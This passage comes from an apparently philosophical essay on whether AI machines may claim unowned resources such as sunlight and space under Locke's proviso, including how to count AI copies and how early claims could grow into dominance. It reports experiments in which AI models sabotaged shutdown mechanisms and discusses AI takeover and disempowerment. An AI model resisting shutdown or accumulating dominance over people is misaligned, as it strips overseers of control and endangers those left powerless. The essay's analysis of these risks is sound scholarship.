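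All of this assumes that a copy can have a claim. Chesterman finds no evidence that any existing AI system is conscious, and thinks granting rights before there is such evidence would "mistake eloquence for experience". He would reconsider if a system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. If machines have no moral standing, the original machine probably had no claim to an equal share, and copying it doesn't create one. If some machines do have standing, or if people give them shares for practical reasons, somebody has to decide how to count them.

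### Ways to count

The table shows how several rules apply to the plateau after a machine, or a group of 1,000, has enclosed 90 units. In the last row, the machine's principal is one of the three residents.

| Who has a share | Each resident's share | The residents' joint share | Enclosed units that require payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The residents and one machine | 25 | 75 | 65 |
| The residents and all 1,000 machines | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
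| The residents and the machines counted as one | 25 | 75 | 65 |
| Everyone present before the copying | 25 | 75 | 65 |
| Human beings only | 33.3 | 100 | 60 |

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a way to tell when several machines amount to one agent for the purposes of legal liability. It uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as separate agents. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily take the blame while Betty carries on, and the law can deter them only by punishing both as one agent. By this test, 1,000 copies with the same goals are one agent, and the residents keep their 75 units.

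Copies may not keep the same goals for long, since each has its own tasks and memories. Each may also want to succeed personally, just as someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which AI models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Models that already did this did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the experiments are weak evidence about how a thousand copies would behave after years of separate work.

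Arbel and colleagues' practical solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. The AI systems in charge would have reason to share control only with others that have the same goals, because anyone else might waste the company's money or computing power. Over time, each A-corp should come to act as a single agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that the cost of registration and capital, and the awkwardness of running so many companies, would discourage AI systems from registering a separate A-corp for every copy.

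Those costs may be enough to deter a machine from registering a second A-corp when doing so brings it little benefit. They might not be enough if each A-corp received an equal share of natural resources. On the plateau, a second A-corp would raise the machine's entitlement from 25 units of light to 40, so registering it would have to cost more than 15 units of light are worth.

Shared goals also seem to be the wrong test for dividing resources, however well they work for punishment. Twins who agree about everything still need food for two people, and nobody would make them split one share. If each copy can fare well or badly on its own, counting 1,000 copies as one leaves each with a fortieth of a unit.

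If shares are fixed at a date, anyone who later creates a new claimant must provide for it from their own share. This removes the reward for copying, whatever the copies are like, but the rule would also apply to parents. If each resident has one child, the six people share 75 units, or 12.5 each, compared with 14.3 if the plateau were divided again among all seven claimants. That is a fairly small loss in return for protection against copying. But if one resident has all three children, that family lives on 6.25 units each while the other two residents have 25 each, and the children have done nothing to deserve it.

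One could recalculate the shares for children but not for copies. This would treat two minds differently because of how they began, but people can't quickly have large numbers of children to win a larger share, whereas a machine could quickly make many copies of itself. The date for counting minds would also have to be unannounced, or the machine would copy itself just beforehand.

Counting only human principals is the simplest rule as long as AI systems are property. It would add up everything a person's machines and companies hold and compare the total with one human share. Companies would have no shares of their own, because people can register them almost as easily as they can copy software. The rule needs reliable records of who ultimately owns each machine. Arbel and colleagues would require the human owners of an A-corp to disclose themselves, and a change of ownership would take effect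 only once it appeared in a public register.

A machine with no principal would have no share under this rule and could take nothing for itself. That seems right for lost software, but not for a mind with moral standing, which would depend entirely on what others chose to give it. One could require makers to provide for such minds, as parents must for their children. But the maker on the plateau has only 25 units of light, enough to run 500 of the 1,000 copies if each needs 0.05 units. The other 500 would have a fair complaint against their maker, but only the residents would have light to spare.

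## Objections to one-sided taking and to the proviso itself

Every reading of the proviso so far lets a taker claim a resource first and settle with other people afterwards. Some philosophers think nobody can acquire property this way, however much they leave for others. Others think the proviso is a mistake, or that takers almost always satisfy it without trying.

### Binding others by one's own act

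When the machine fences 90 units of light on the plateau, it gives the three residents a new duty to keep out. Samuel Pufendorf doubted that a physical act like seizing something could alone impose a duty on people who are naturally equal, so he required their consent. Kant, in *The Science of Right*, bases a similar objection on freedom. He thinks each person is born with only one right, to be independent of other people's will as far as everyone else can be too. So nobody may bind others to more than they could bind him to in return. Kant concludes that one person can't create new duties for others by his will alone.

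Kant thinks ownership needs the united will of everyone, which exists only where people live under common laws. Until then a holding is provisional. The holder may keep others off it, but only as long as they refuse to join him under a common authority. Once they are willing, he must let that authority decide. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, sees this as a direct argument against the Lockean view that property can be fully settled without a state. Messina (2019), in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis*, argues that in a world like ours property rights always remain provisional.

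On the plateau, the machine could turn away someone who came to smash its panels. But if the residents proposed a court with power over both sides, the machine would have to accept the court's ruling on the 90 units, even if it had satisfied every version of the proviso. Claims in space would also be provisional, because a licence from one country's regulator doesn't express the will of people in other countries who lose the use of an orbit.

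In *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, van der Vossen points out that the objection is about a taker's authority to impose duties on others without their consent, so neither leaving enough for them nor compensating them answers it. Similarly, a man who took control of his neighbour's schedule would lack the authority to do so even if he left most of her afternoons free. Van der Vossen nevertheless defends one-sided taking, because people impose duties on each other without consent all the time. In his example, Andy, who had shaved his head, lets his hair grow. Beth now has a duty not to touch the hair, but only because she already had a duty not to touch Andy without permission. If people have a natural right to own property, as van der Vossen argues, a taker may likewise only be applying an existing duty to a new object.

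A machine probably does not have such a natural right, although its human principal would. The residents would have it too, and the machine's fence leaves them little chance to exercise it, so it is odd to defend the fence by appealing to that right.

Kant's objection doesn't depend on how much anyone gains from trade, so it applies in full to a machine that needs nothing from its neighbours. It may even be stronger in that case, because farmers with similar tools can fence land in reply, whereas the residents have only 10 units left to fence.

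### The liberty that non-owners lose

The philosopher Allan Gibbard made a related argument in 1976. Before anyone owns anything, all people are at liberty to use whatever they find, but when someone comes to own a thing, the others lose their liberty to use it. Wheeler (1980), in *Natural Property Rights as Body Rights*, reports Gibbard's view that nothing one person does to a thing, even clearing a field and planting it with corn, can justify this loss without the others' consent.

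If property needs everyone's consent, people who produce nothing can refuse to give up their liberty until the producers promise them a share of the output, which could amount to a guaranteed income. *Gibbard on Locke* (2014), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, draws out this result. Locke lets labour end other people's rights without their consent. The notes report Gibbard's view that this makes sense only if each person's acts should neither benefit nor harm anyone else, unless that person chooses to share the benefits. That principle wouldn't help the machine much, since its fence harms the residents.

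A serious problem with requiring consent is that anyone can hold out. If each unit of light is again worth 0.8 units of power to the machine, enclosing 90 units would be worth 72 units of power, and each of the three residents could demand nearly all of it. Gibbard also sees a problem with later generations, because if every new generation can demand a share, the older one has less reason to produce anything. An imagined agreement with people not yet born isn't consent. The 2013 notes in Pomona College's *Gibbard on Locke* mention a less drastic possibility, which is ownership that lapses when a resource becomes scarce. A title to land that was plentiful in 1876 might then have run out by 1976.

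The need for consent matters more when the taker is a machine that doesn't trade and has no use for the residents' labour or goods. The residents would have nothing to sell it in a market, but if it needed their permission, they would have one thing it couldn't make for itself.

Wheeler tries to answer Gibbard by starting with the human body, which other people have no right to use. Someone who eats unowned food turns it into part of his body, and it becomes his without anyone's consent. Wheeler argues that the same is true of someone who builds an artificial leg out of scrap. He then argues that body parts don't have to be attached, have feeling or obey their owner directly, so a planted cornfield doesn't differ from an arm in any way that matters. He finds no upper limit on what a person can come to own this way. He adds that if we were agents made of wires and electric motors, we would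 have the same rights over our metal and plastic parts.

By this reasoning, a machine that counted as an agent could cover the plateau with solar panels and claim them as part of its body. The residents would have no more claim to the panels than to a stranger's spare kidney. But Wheeler assumes that the first taking satisfies the proviso, and he admits that rights over one's body depend on what the body does to others. People may breathe out in a classroom only because their breath doesn't kill anyone there. Panels that absorb the light the residents need to live seem more like deadly breath than like a spare kidney.

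### A rule that each owner must apply alone

Varden holds Lockeans to Locke's own standard. Locke says that people without a government are subject only to the law of nature and not to anyone's arbitrary will. For that to be true, each person must be able to apply the proviso on their own and get an answer that doesn't depend on anybody's preferences. Varden argues this is impossible. If you take one lake and tell me another is just as good, I can ask why you don't take the other one. Knowing more about the lakes wouldn't settle it, since they differ in many ways and people can reasonably disagree about which differences count.

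Trade makes the problem worse. Varden imagines two people, A and B, who each hold 15 units of land. A sells 8 units to B in return for wine and drinks it. Then C arrives, entitled to 10 units. A has 7 left and needs 5 to live on, so can spare only 2, and the other 8 must come from B. B bought that land with the product of years of work on a fair share of the original land. The proviso therefore requires B to give up land that B's right to the fruits of that labour protects.

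Varden also rejects the defence that the market as a whole provides for newcomers. If one generous landowner finds work for all of them, that doesn't excuse a neighbour who took too much. A machine that gave the residents nothing couldn't justify its taking by citing the help they received from others.

She doesn't claim to have conclusively refuted the proviso. One could reply that hard cases don't make easy ones doubtful, and that whoever takes the last well in a desert has plainly not left as good for others. This seems right, but most cases are harder. When residents have reasonable grounds to dispute a machine's estimate of what it left them, enforcing the estimate subjects them to the machine's judgement, even if the machine is honest.

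Varden's point about shares is especially serious when the machine taking resources doesn't trade. Sreenivasan and Otsuka measure a fair share by the welfare people can get from it. Varden notes that land with oil under it may be worth a great deal to someone who can sell the oil and nothing to someone who can't. She adds that, without a state, nobody does wrong by refusing to trade on equal terms. If the machine were the only buyer, it could make its neighbours' shares nearly worthless by no longer buying.

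### A proviso that nearly every taking breaks

Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, accepts the proviso and argues that it rules out almost all private property in natural resources. On this version, a taking succeeds if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The taker's claims leave nobody worse off, assuming that everyone respects them.
- Nobody would be worse off if the taker later waived some of those claims and kept the rest.

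The baseline is the nearest possible world in which the taker never existed but people still have any benefits and costs the taker had already brought them. A machine that had cured a few diseases therefore couldn't count those cures as compensation for whatever it enclosed later.

The condition on claims is already demanding, because a claim fails it if even one person is left worse off. The owner of a fishpond may prevent overfishing and leave nearly everyone better off, but someone who only wanted fish this month still loses. People can also lose bargaining power. If a neighbour would have paid them to stay off some unowned land, they lose that payment once the neighbour owns it.

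To explain the condition on waivers, Spafford imagines an explorer who claims a waterfall where a hiker wants to swim every morning. The hiker's sunscreen would permanently make the only drinking water taste of soap, which she would hate more than never swimming. Keeping her out altogether therefore leaves her better off. But the explorer could let her swim once and then exclude her for good, leaving her with soapy water and no more swims. The claim fails because the explorer would have this power.

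On the plateau, the machine sells power and leaves each resident with the equivalent of 12 units, so its claims seem to satisfy the condition on claims. But the machine could waive its claims for outsiders it had invited while keeping them against the residents. If the outsiders' panels covered all 90 units, the machine would have no power to sell, and the residents would be left with about 3.3 units each. The enclosure fails even if the machine never intends to waive its claims in this way.

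It is less clear that an owner should lose a title because of something the owner could do but never does. Spafford answers that no acceptable moral theory lets people choose to leave others worse off in this way. Owners could instead keep their titles but lack the power to make harmful waivers. Spafford replies that, on one common theory, a claim its holder can't waive isn't a right, and that a title reduced until it was harmless might be too small to be worth having. These replies are less persuasive for machines, because nobody needs a machine to have full control over its claims, and even a much smaller title might be enough to run a power station.

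The conclusion also applies only to resources that are scarce and useful to others, which is why Spafford says that "practically" all takings fail. If the machine mines rock that nobody else could ever use, no pattern of waivers leaves the residents worse off than if the machine had never existed. The proviso could therefore allow a machine to take an asteroid that nobody else would ever have reached, even though it forbids fencing a garden.

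Spafford's argument against Nozick's baseline is convincing. Nozick can be read as allowing any taking that leaves people better off than they would be in a world without property. Spafford compares this with a nurse who hides a small metal ball in a patient's chest during a life-saving operation. The patient is better off than she would have been without the operation, but that doesn't justify hiding the ball. Likewise, the benefits of other people's farms and factories don't justify the machine's fence.

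When the machine has no reason to trade, the disputed condition on waivers is no longer needed. The residents fall from 10 units to 3.3 with no compensating gain, which the condition on claims already forbids.

### Doing without the proviso

Many libertarians would drop the proviso. Kinsella, in *Down With the Lockean Proviso*, cites Murray Rothbard, Hans-Hermann Hoppe and Anthony de Jasay among its critics, and argues that only a thing's owner has grounds to object when someone else uses it, which would mean that nobody can object to the use of unowned light. *On Original Appropriation* finds the same idea in Jan Narveson's work, which describes the unowned world as "just stuff, devoid of moral qualities".

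This argument supports using the light better than it supports the fence. Because nobody owns the light, neither the residents nor the machine has a right to stop the other from using it. Justifying the fence still requires a reason why being first gives the machine that right.

Makovi (2015), in *The “Self-Defeating Morality” of the Lockean Proviso*, argues that the proviso undermines the purpose of property. He draws on the economist Harold Demsetz's account of hunters who had little reason to own hunting grounds until the fur trade made furs valuable. They then hunted much more, each hunter's catch left significantly less for the others, and property rights developed. On this account, people have a reason to create property only once a resource is scarce. But that is also when a taker can't leave enough for others, so the proviso forbids property wherever it would be useful. Makovi adds,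 following Hoppe, that property prevents conflict over scarce things, and that enforcing the proviso would make it less able to do so.

Makovi grants that someone who cares only about duties and not results could keep the proviso. He also says his argument against the proviso doesn't apply to Nozick's version, which he rejects on the separate ground that nobody can compare different people's welfare.

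The argument depends on treating "scarce" as the opposite of "enough, and as good". Economists call something scarce when there is too little for everything people want to do with it. If ten people each want 12 of a plateau's 100 units of light, light is scarce, but each can take 10 and leave as much for each of the others. A first mover that expects a resource to become scarce can also claim it while it is still plentiful. It can still obey the proviso then, and the proviso determines how much is left when the others arrive.

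The charge that the proviso is self-defeating is much weaker when the machine doesn't trade. The charge depends on the assumption that property exists to produce something worthwhile, such as more efficient use of resources or fewer fights. If the machine's fence brings the residents no benefit and gives them a new reason to fight, enforcing the proviso wouldn't defeat any purpose they share.

### Ruined commons and rich latecomers

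David Schmidtz defends first taking without rejecting the proviso. He argues that people who leave a scarce resource open to all will probably ruin it, so that "leaving goods in the commons fails to satisfy the Proviso", as Makovi quotes him. Suppose a pond holds 1,000 fish and gains 200 a year. If ten families each catch 40 a year, they will empty it in five years, after catching 2,000 fish. An owner who limits the catch to 200 a year will match that total in ten years and can carry on indefinitely.

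This is a good reason to restrict access to ponds, and perhaps to crowded orbits. It is a much weaker reason to enclose sunlight, which overuse can't destroy. It also doesn't show that the first taker should own the pond, since the ten families could agree on the same limit. Makovi himself points out that the gain takes time, and that in the very short run whatever one person takes is lost to everyone else.

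Preston Werner objects that people can lose resources without overusing them. In one of his cases, a tsunami destroys what one person owns and spares what another owns, so the proviso may still require compensation even though no commons was ever in danger. Makovi replies that nobody would have claimed these resources, because they weren't scarce or expected to become scarce. But a machine that can store things with little effort might claim them anyway, in case they become scarce.

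Schmidtz also denies that the first owners benefit most from original appropriation. He calls it "a cornucopia of wealth, but mainly for latecomers", in a passage that Kinsella quotes. The earliest owners never imagined many things that people now take for granted. Property lets people trade, and trade creates wealth for those who come later.

Like Kogelmann and Ogden's model, this argument depends on the premise that the owner wants something other people can supply. The premise fails if the owner is a machine that wants nothing from latecomers. The machine could own the pond, protect every fish in it and never sell one. The resource would survive, as Schmidtz's argument about the commons predicts, but people would get nothing from it.

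The benefits might still reach people in other ways. People might copy the machine's inventions, but they would need light and materials to use them. The machine's principal would presumably want some things from other people, but one rich principal can employ only a limited number of neighbours. A government could tax the machine and share the proceeds, even if the machine never traded with anyone. But the residents' gains would then come from the tax, and they couldn't count on those gains unless someone had the power to collect it.

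## How early claims could grow into dominance

A government can tax a machine only if the machine can't refuse to pay, and that depends on how large the machine or its principal is compared with everyone else. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He gives one argument about growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger, and another about unclaimed resources, most of them in space. He describes both as tentative.

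### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output to pay for still more workers. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

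He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. An economy that follows the equation grows at a percentage rate of k times its current size. Suppose two countries start at sizes 2 and 1, with k = 0.01 and time in years. At first, the larger one grows 2 per cent a year and the smaller one 1 per cent.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
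| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The gap grows very little for the first twenty years, then widens quickly. In year 50 the equation gives the larger country an infinite economy, so it must stop applying before then. The argument depends only on growth staying fast for long enough. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all output. He finds it plausible that output could double in weeks with mature technology.

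### Trade, copying and the fear of being next

The equation treats each country as isolated. If countries trade, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. Suppose the country of size 2 faces three countries of size 1 that trade freely with each other and so grow like one economy of size 3. After 30 years the bloc has reached size 30 and the large country size 5, so the large country's share of the total has fallen from 40 per cent to 14.

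A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and multiplying that ratio by eight would bring the American share of world output to about 73 per cent.)

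No country is self-sufficient either, so a leader that suddenly stopped trading would have to rebuild whole industries, including much of the supply chain for advanced chips. Davidson replies that if the break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If output was doubling every year by then, the leader would recover quickly. The reply is weaker if the break has to come earlier, while growth is still slow.

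Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it. A buyer can take a robot apart, and a company with access to a rival's AI model can train its own model on the outputs. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country. If American AI companies competed to advise German manufacturers, Germany would end up with many of the new robots. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc is most likely to make that effort, by extending today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

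This objection is weaker against a single machine than against a country. American companies would spread American technology because they compete with each other for customers. A thousand copies of one machine with the same goals would have no such reason to sell to outsiders.

The same goes for an objection about precedent. If 51 people out of 100 equals form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. Assadi's case for AI property rights relies on a similar fear. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop its own citizens from splitting off. A machine that acts as one agent has no factions that could split off.

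### One company and nine months

Davidson also works out what a single company would need to become dominant. It would first have to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it nearly all the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality. It would still need factories, robots and power stations, but no company could buy more than a small part of the world's productive physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion.

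A company that leads in AI might build its own equipment. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of equipment that can make more equipment, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the equipment doubles every month, the company ends up with $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has combined. With one doubling fewer, it would have $256 trillion, which is less than everyone else has combined.

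The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson estimated elsewhere that, soon after AI matches human abilities, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. He originally thought the company would probably fail, but later added that faster doubling is more plausible if growth starts from the much stronger AI that might follow a period of rapid self-improvement in software. Even then, the company's own government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, and nine months may be long enough for it to notice.

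The company would buy nearly everything it needed, so the proviso would hardly restrict it until it ran short of things to buy.

### Making a lead permanent

A lead based on technology alone may not last. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it will run out of things to discover, and the others will catch up. But if it claims 90 per cent of the unowned resources while it is ahead, it will still have them after everyone's technology is equal.

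Most of those resources are in space. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, less than a billionth of the total. Collecting a thousandth of the Sun's output would yield about two million times the power that reaches the Earth as sunlight. Existing law, as described earlier, does little to stop a first mover from collecting that energy.

Claiming resources in proportion to economic output makes a country's lead permanent but doesn't enlarge it. A country with 60 per cent of world output that takes 60 per cent of the Sun's light is no further ahead than before. Its lead grows only if claiming is winner-takes-all, so that 60 per cent of output is enough to get, say, 95 per cent of the light. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

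A head start could have this effect if resource collectors can be used to make more collectors. Suppose two equally strong countries can each double their solar collectors every year, and one starts four years before the other. While both keep doubling, the early starter has 16 times as many collectors. When they run out of material or good orbits, it has about 94 per cent of the total.

If the other country had the same technology, it would know what was at stake and would start at once. A four-year delay is more likely if it lacks the technology or doesn't realise what the leader is doing. For the first few years, the leader's project might look much like an ordinary asteroid mine, which also needs solar panels.

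Rivals could also use force. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, which is a large omission, since countries that expect to be outgrown have the most reason to fight while they still can. The economist David Haddock observes in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* that the Normans knew the Saxons had been in England first but did not care. An early claim is worth something only if its holder, or a government on its side, can defend it. A leader might buy time by credibly promising not to interfere with other countries, and the promise might be sincere.

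### How quickly someone could build a swarm

The best-known plan for collecting most of the Sun's light comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They assume that machines will eventually be able to do any task that people can do, including building more machines, so a project's size is no obstacle. Machines mine Mercury and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes a swarm of solar collectors. The collectors send power back to Mercury to launch more material. If it takes five years to turn each batch of rock into working collectors, the machines take the planet apart in about 31 years and do most of the work in the last four.

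An unpublished model that builds on this plan estimates what a late start would cost. Once income from the collectors begins to fund more collectors, their total area is about 80 times the original after four years and 150 times after five. If the first mover began with $500 million, a rival would need about $40 billion to match it after four years and $75 billion after five. These figures are tentative because outsiders can't check the model's assumptions. They also depend on a latecomer paying the same price per collector, though it might be able to copy a cheaper design. Growth also slows. The area roughly triples each year at first but doesn't quite double in the fifth year, so a simple doubling rule would overstate the value of a long head start.

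Heat may slow the work down much more. In *Eternity in six hours*, the swarm sends Mercury a large part of the Sun's output. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all of the Sun's output reached the planet and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin. The job would take more than 50 years with the surface kept at 4,000 kelvin, and about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin, where rock begins to melt. IFLScience cites an estimate of 174 years for a version that starts more slowly.

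These doubts weaken the case for a complete swarm more than the case for dominance. At 4,000 kelvin, Mercury could still radiate about 10²¹ watts, roughly 6,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Whoever ran machinery using that much power would outgrow everyone else long before using up the planet. They might not even need Mercury, since asteroids are spread out and lose heat more easily, and thinner collectors would take less material.

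### What a race costs

When several parties can see that a resource will be valuable, each has a reason to claim it before the others do, often before it is worth having. Haddock gives the example of a farmer in the eastern United States whose tools and labour earn 200 a year. On an empty plot in the West they would earn 200 in a certain year, and 10 more each year after that. The farmer should move in that year. But if the land goes to whoever occupies it first, somebody will move a year early and lose 10 to get it, and somebody else will move a year before them. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the winner arrives ten years too soon. The losses from those ten years are worth exactly as much as all the extra income the plot will ever yield, so nobody gains anything from the new land.

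*Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli 2004) gives a general version. Let C be the cost of making a claim, r the interest rate, and g the rate at which the resource's yearly yield grows. Someone with no rivals waits until the yield reaches r × C, because until then waiting saves more in interest than the yield is worth. Equal rivals claim as soon as the resource is worth C, when the yield is only (r − g) × C.

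Suppose a site on an asteroid costs 100 to claim. It would yield 1 this year, the yield grows by 5 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The table shows the result under four arrangements, with gains valued at the date of the claim.

| Who may claim the site | Year of claim | Site's value then | Taker's gain | Others' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One party with no rivals | 46 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
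| Several equal rivals | 32 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One party with a cost of 60, and rivals with a cost of 100 | just before 32 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Several equal rivals, with half of each year's yield going to others | 46 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The equal rivals waste everything. The party with a cost of 60 wastes very little, because it only has to move slightly before its rivals would, and it would have claimed the site in year 36 anyway. If its cost were 40, it would choose year 28 and its rivals wouldn't affect it. So the race wastes less when one party is further ahead, but the leader keeps the value that isn't wasted. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) finds that the law tends to limit racing by assigning possession when the claimants differ most. This is sensible for farmland, but applied to the solar system, it would mean giving the prize to a first mover as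 soon as it had a clear lead.

A large lead does not always prevent waste either, because parties may spend heavily to get it. Lueck and Miceli point out that if rivals can buy the leader's advantage, they become equals again and the whole value can disappear. A contest to build the best AI could waste the value of resources in space years before anyone reached them.

The last row of the table is relevant to the equal-share reading, under which a taker pays others for its excess. Since racers keep only half the yield, they have less reason to hurry, and in this example they wait until exactly the right year. The 100 they would have wasted goes to other people. The best payment is a fraction g/r of the yield, which is a half here. A larger payment would make racers wait too long, which is the danger Kogelmann and Ogden emphasise. But in their model only one household at a time can claim land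 for free, so there is no race, and the model leaves out this advantage of making takers pay.

The evidence on how much real races waste is mixed. Land in Oklahoma was opened to settlers in several stages from 22 April 1889, mostly through races to stake out free farms. Allen and Leonard (2020), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, examined more than 73,000 claims and found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, as the theory predicts. Bohanon and Coelho (1998) concluded that the settlers lost some, if not all, of the benefit of the free land. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, criticised homesteading more generally for causing wasteful races. But Lueck and Miceli cite studies of homesteads, patents, mining and radio frequencies that found little waste.

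### Racing between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes the most extreme version of the problem. The economist Robin Hanson imagines colonists who spread from star to star by sending out small ships he calls seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights ahead of ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so each star system goes to whoever gets there first.

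Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive the trip. The colonists could have sent the seeds faster and lost more of them, and as long as one survived, their line would have continued and arrived earlier. Colonists who do this pull ahead of the others. At the front of the wave, speed therefore keeps rising until only one seed from each colony survives on average, and colonists use nearly everything a star system can quickly produce to reach the next one. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. If they kept their ancestors' goals, even the colonists who fell behind would mostly try to catch up and would build little that lasts.

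The model describes a wave of colonists who have been spreading for a very long time, have varied goals and cannot coordinate. Hanson (2008) says that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate. Patience would also help colonists who care about more than speed. Because the universe is expanding, colonists can reach only a limited number of galaxies, so the race has an end. The patient ones could travel as fast as everyone else and start using their star systems once there was nowhere left to go. If carrying the instructions to do this slowed their ships by a trillionth, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

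The destruction of resources in Hanson's model also depends on competition between colonisers. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start colonising the entire reachable universe. A party that already controlled most of that output would have ample energy for the launch, and might be the only one that did. Without rivals, it would have no reason to burn up a star system to arrive sooner. Far more of the universe would survive than in Hanson's model, but a single party would own all of it.

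## Whether dominance breaks the proviso

A party that became dominant by claiming unowned resources, without force or theft, could defend itself with this argument:

1. Nobody owns the resources.
2. Taking each of them leaves nobody below the baseline.
3. Anyone may take an unowned resource if doing so leaves nobody below the baseline.
4. If every taking in a series is permissible, so is the whole series.
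5. A series of such takings can make the taker dominant.
6. So a party may permissibly become dominant.

Much of space is plausibly unowned, and a long enough head start there could lead to dominance. The other premises are harder to defend. People can lose security or bargaining power while their income stays the same, and takings that are harmless individually may be harmful together. It may also be wrong to put people at one's mercy, even if they are comfortable.

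### Goods that depend on what others have

Philosophers call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. A bachelor's degree, for example, is less help in finding a job when most applicants have a master's. Food is different, since one person having more doesn't shrink another's supply. Christopher Freiman's *Priority and Position* quotes Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who argue that growth can't gradually improve the position of people who have less of a positional good. Freiman disagrees, because highly educated people may start new industries that create better jobs for everyone else.

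Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, explains when that reply works. Some goods are "position-sensitive", which means their value happens to depend on rank. Growth can make up for a low rank in education, and employers could stop rewarding qualifications that a job doesn't need. Other goods are "position-defined", because having them consists in holding a certain rank. Nobody can increase the supply of first places in a race, and giving every runner a gold medal would destroy what the winner wanted.

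Bargaining power depends mostly on how one party's position compares with the other's. Suppose a machine and a country can produce 100 together and 20 each alone. If they split the gain from cooperating evenly, each gets 50. The machine then takes some asteroids that nobody was using, and can now produce 70 alone. If their joint output is still 100, cooperation adds only 10, so the machine gets 75 and the country 25. But if the asteroids also raise joint output to 150, the country gets 50 again. Growth in joint output can therefore make up the country's loss, but it won't always.

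The fall from 50 to 25 puts the country below the baseline on some comparisons but not others. If the machine had left the asteroids alone, the country would have 50. If the machine had never existed, which is close to the baseline that Spafford uses, the country would have only 20. Nozick wouldn't count the loss at all, since the country wasn't using the asteroids and has only become less useful to its trading partner.

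A loss of security is harder to repair. Suppose the three residents of the plateau draw 30 units of power between them and a machine draws 20, so they have a fair chance of defending themselves in a conflict. The machine then gets another 1,000 units from rock that nobody else could use. The residents still have their 30 units, but their share of the plateau's power has fallen from 60 per cent to about 3. Growth will restore their position only if their power grows faster than the machine's.

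The ability to resist someone is therefore close to a positional good, although relative strength isn't all that matters. Defence can take fewer resources than attack, and a weak party with highly destructive weapons can deter a strong one. If the residents could still deter the machine from doing what it wanted to them, it wouldn't yet be dominant.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, warns against assuming that humans must lose power whenever AI systems gain it. That assumption confuses power *to* do things with power *over* people. Power over people requires someone to be subject to it, but everyone can gain power to do things at once, as when a researcher cures cancer and becomes rich while the patients become healthier. Bales argues that AI systems with goals would mainly seek power to do things, so people who expect humans to lose power need a further reason.

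A machine's taking of resources could leave others worse off in several ways. The easily reached stocks of a resource may be limited, so that one party's supply comes at others' expense. The machine may use its new abilities to control people, or change the world in ways that make their lives harder. None of these follows just from the machine becoming more capable. Dominance, however, already involves a comparison with others. The machine on the plateau might never use its 1,000 units against the residents, but it has gained the ability to do so.

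Under Nozick's proviso, this insecurity still isn't a loss, because the residents had no use for the rock. They would be just as insecure if the machine had become equally strong through a better solar panel. A defender of the proviso can fairly say that the taking didn't make them insecure, and that they are objecting to the machine's strength.

### Harmless steps that add up

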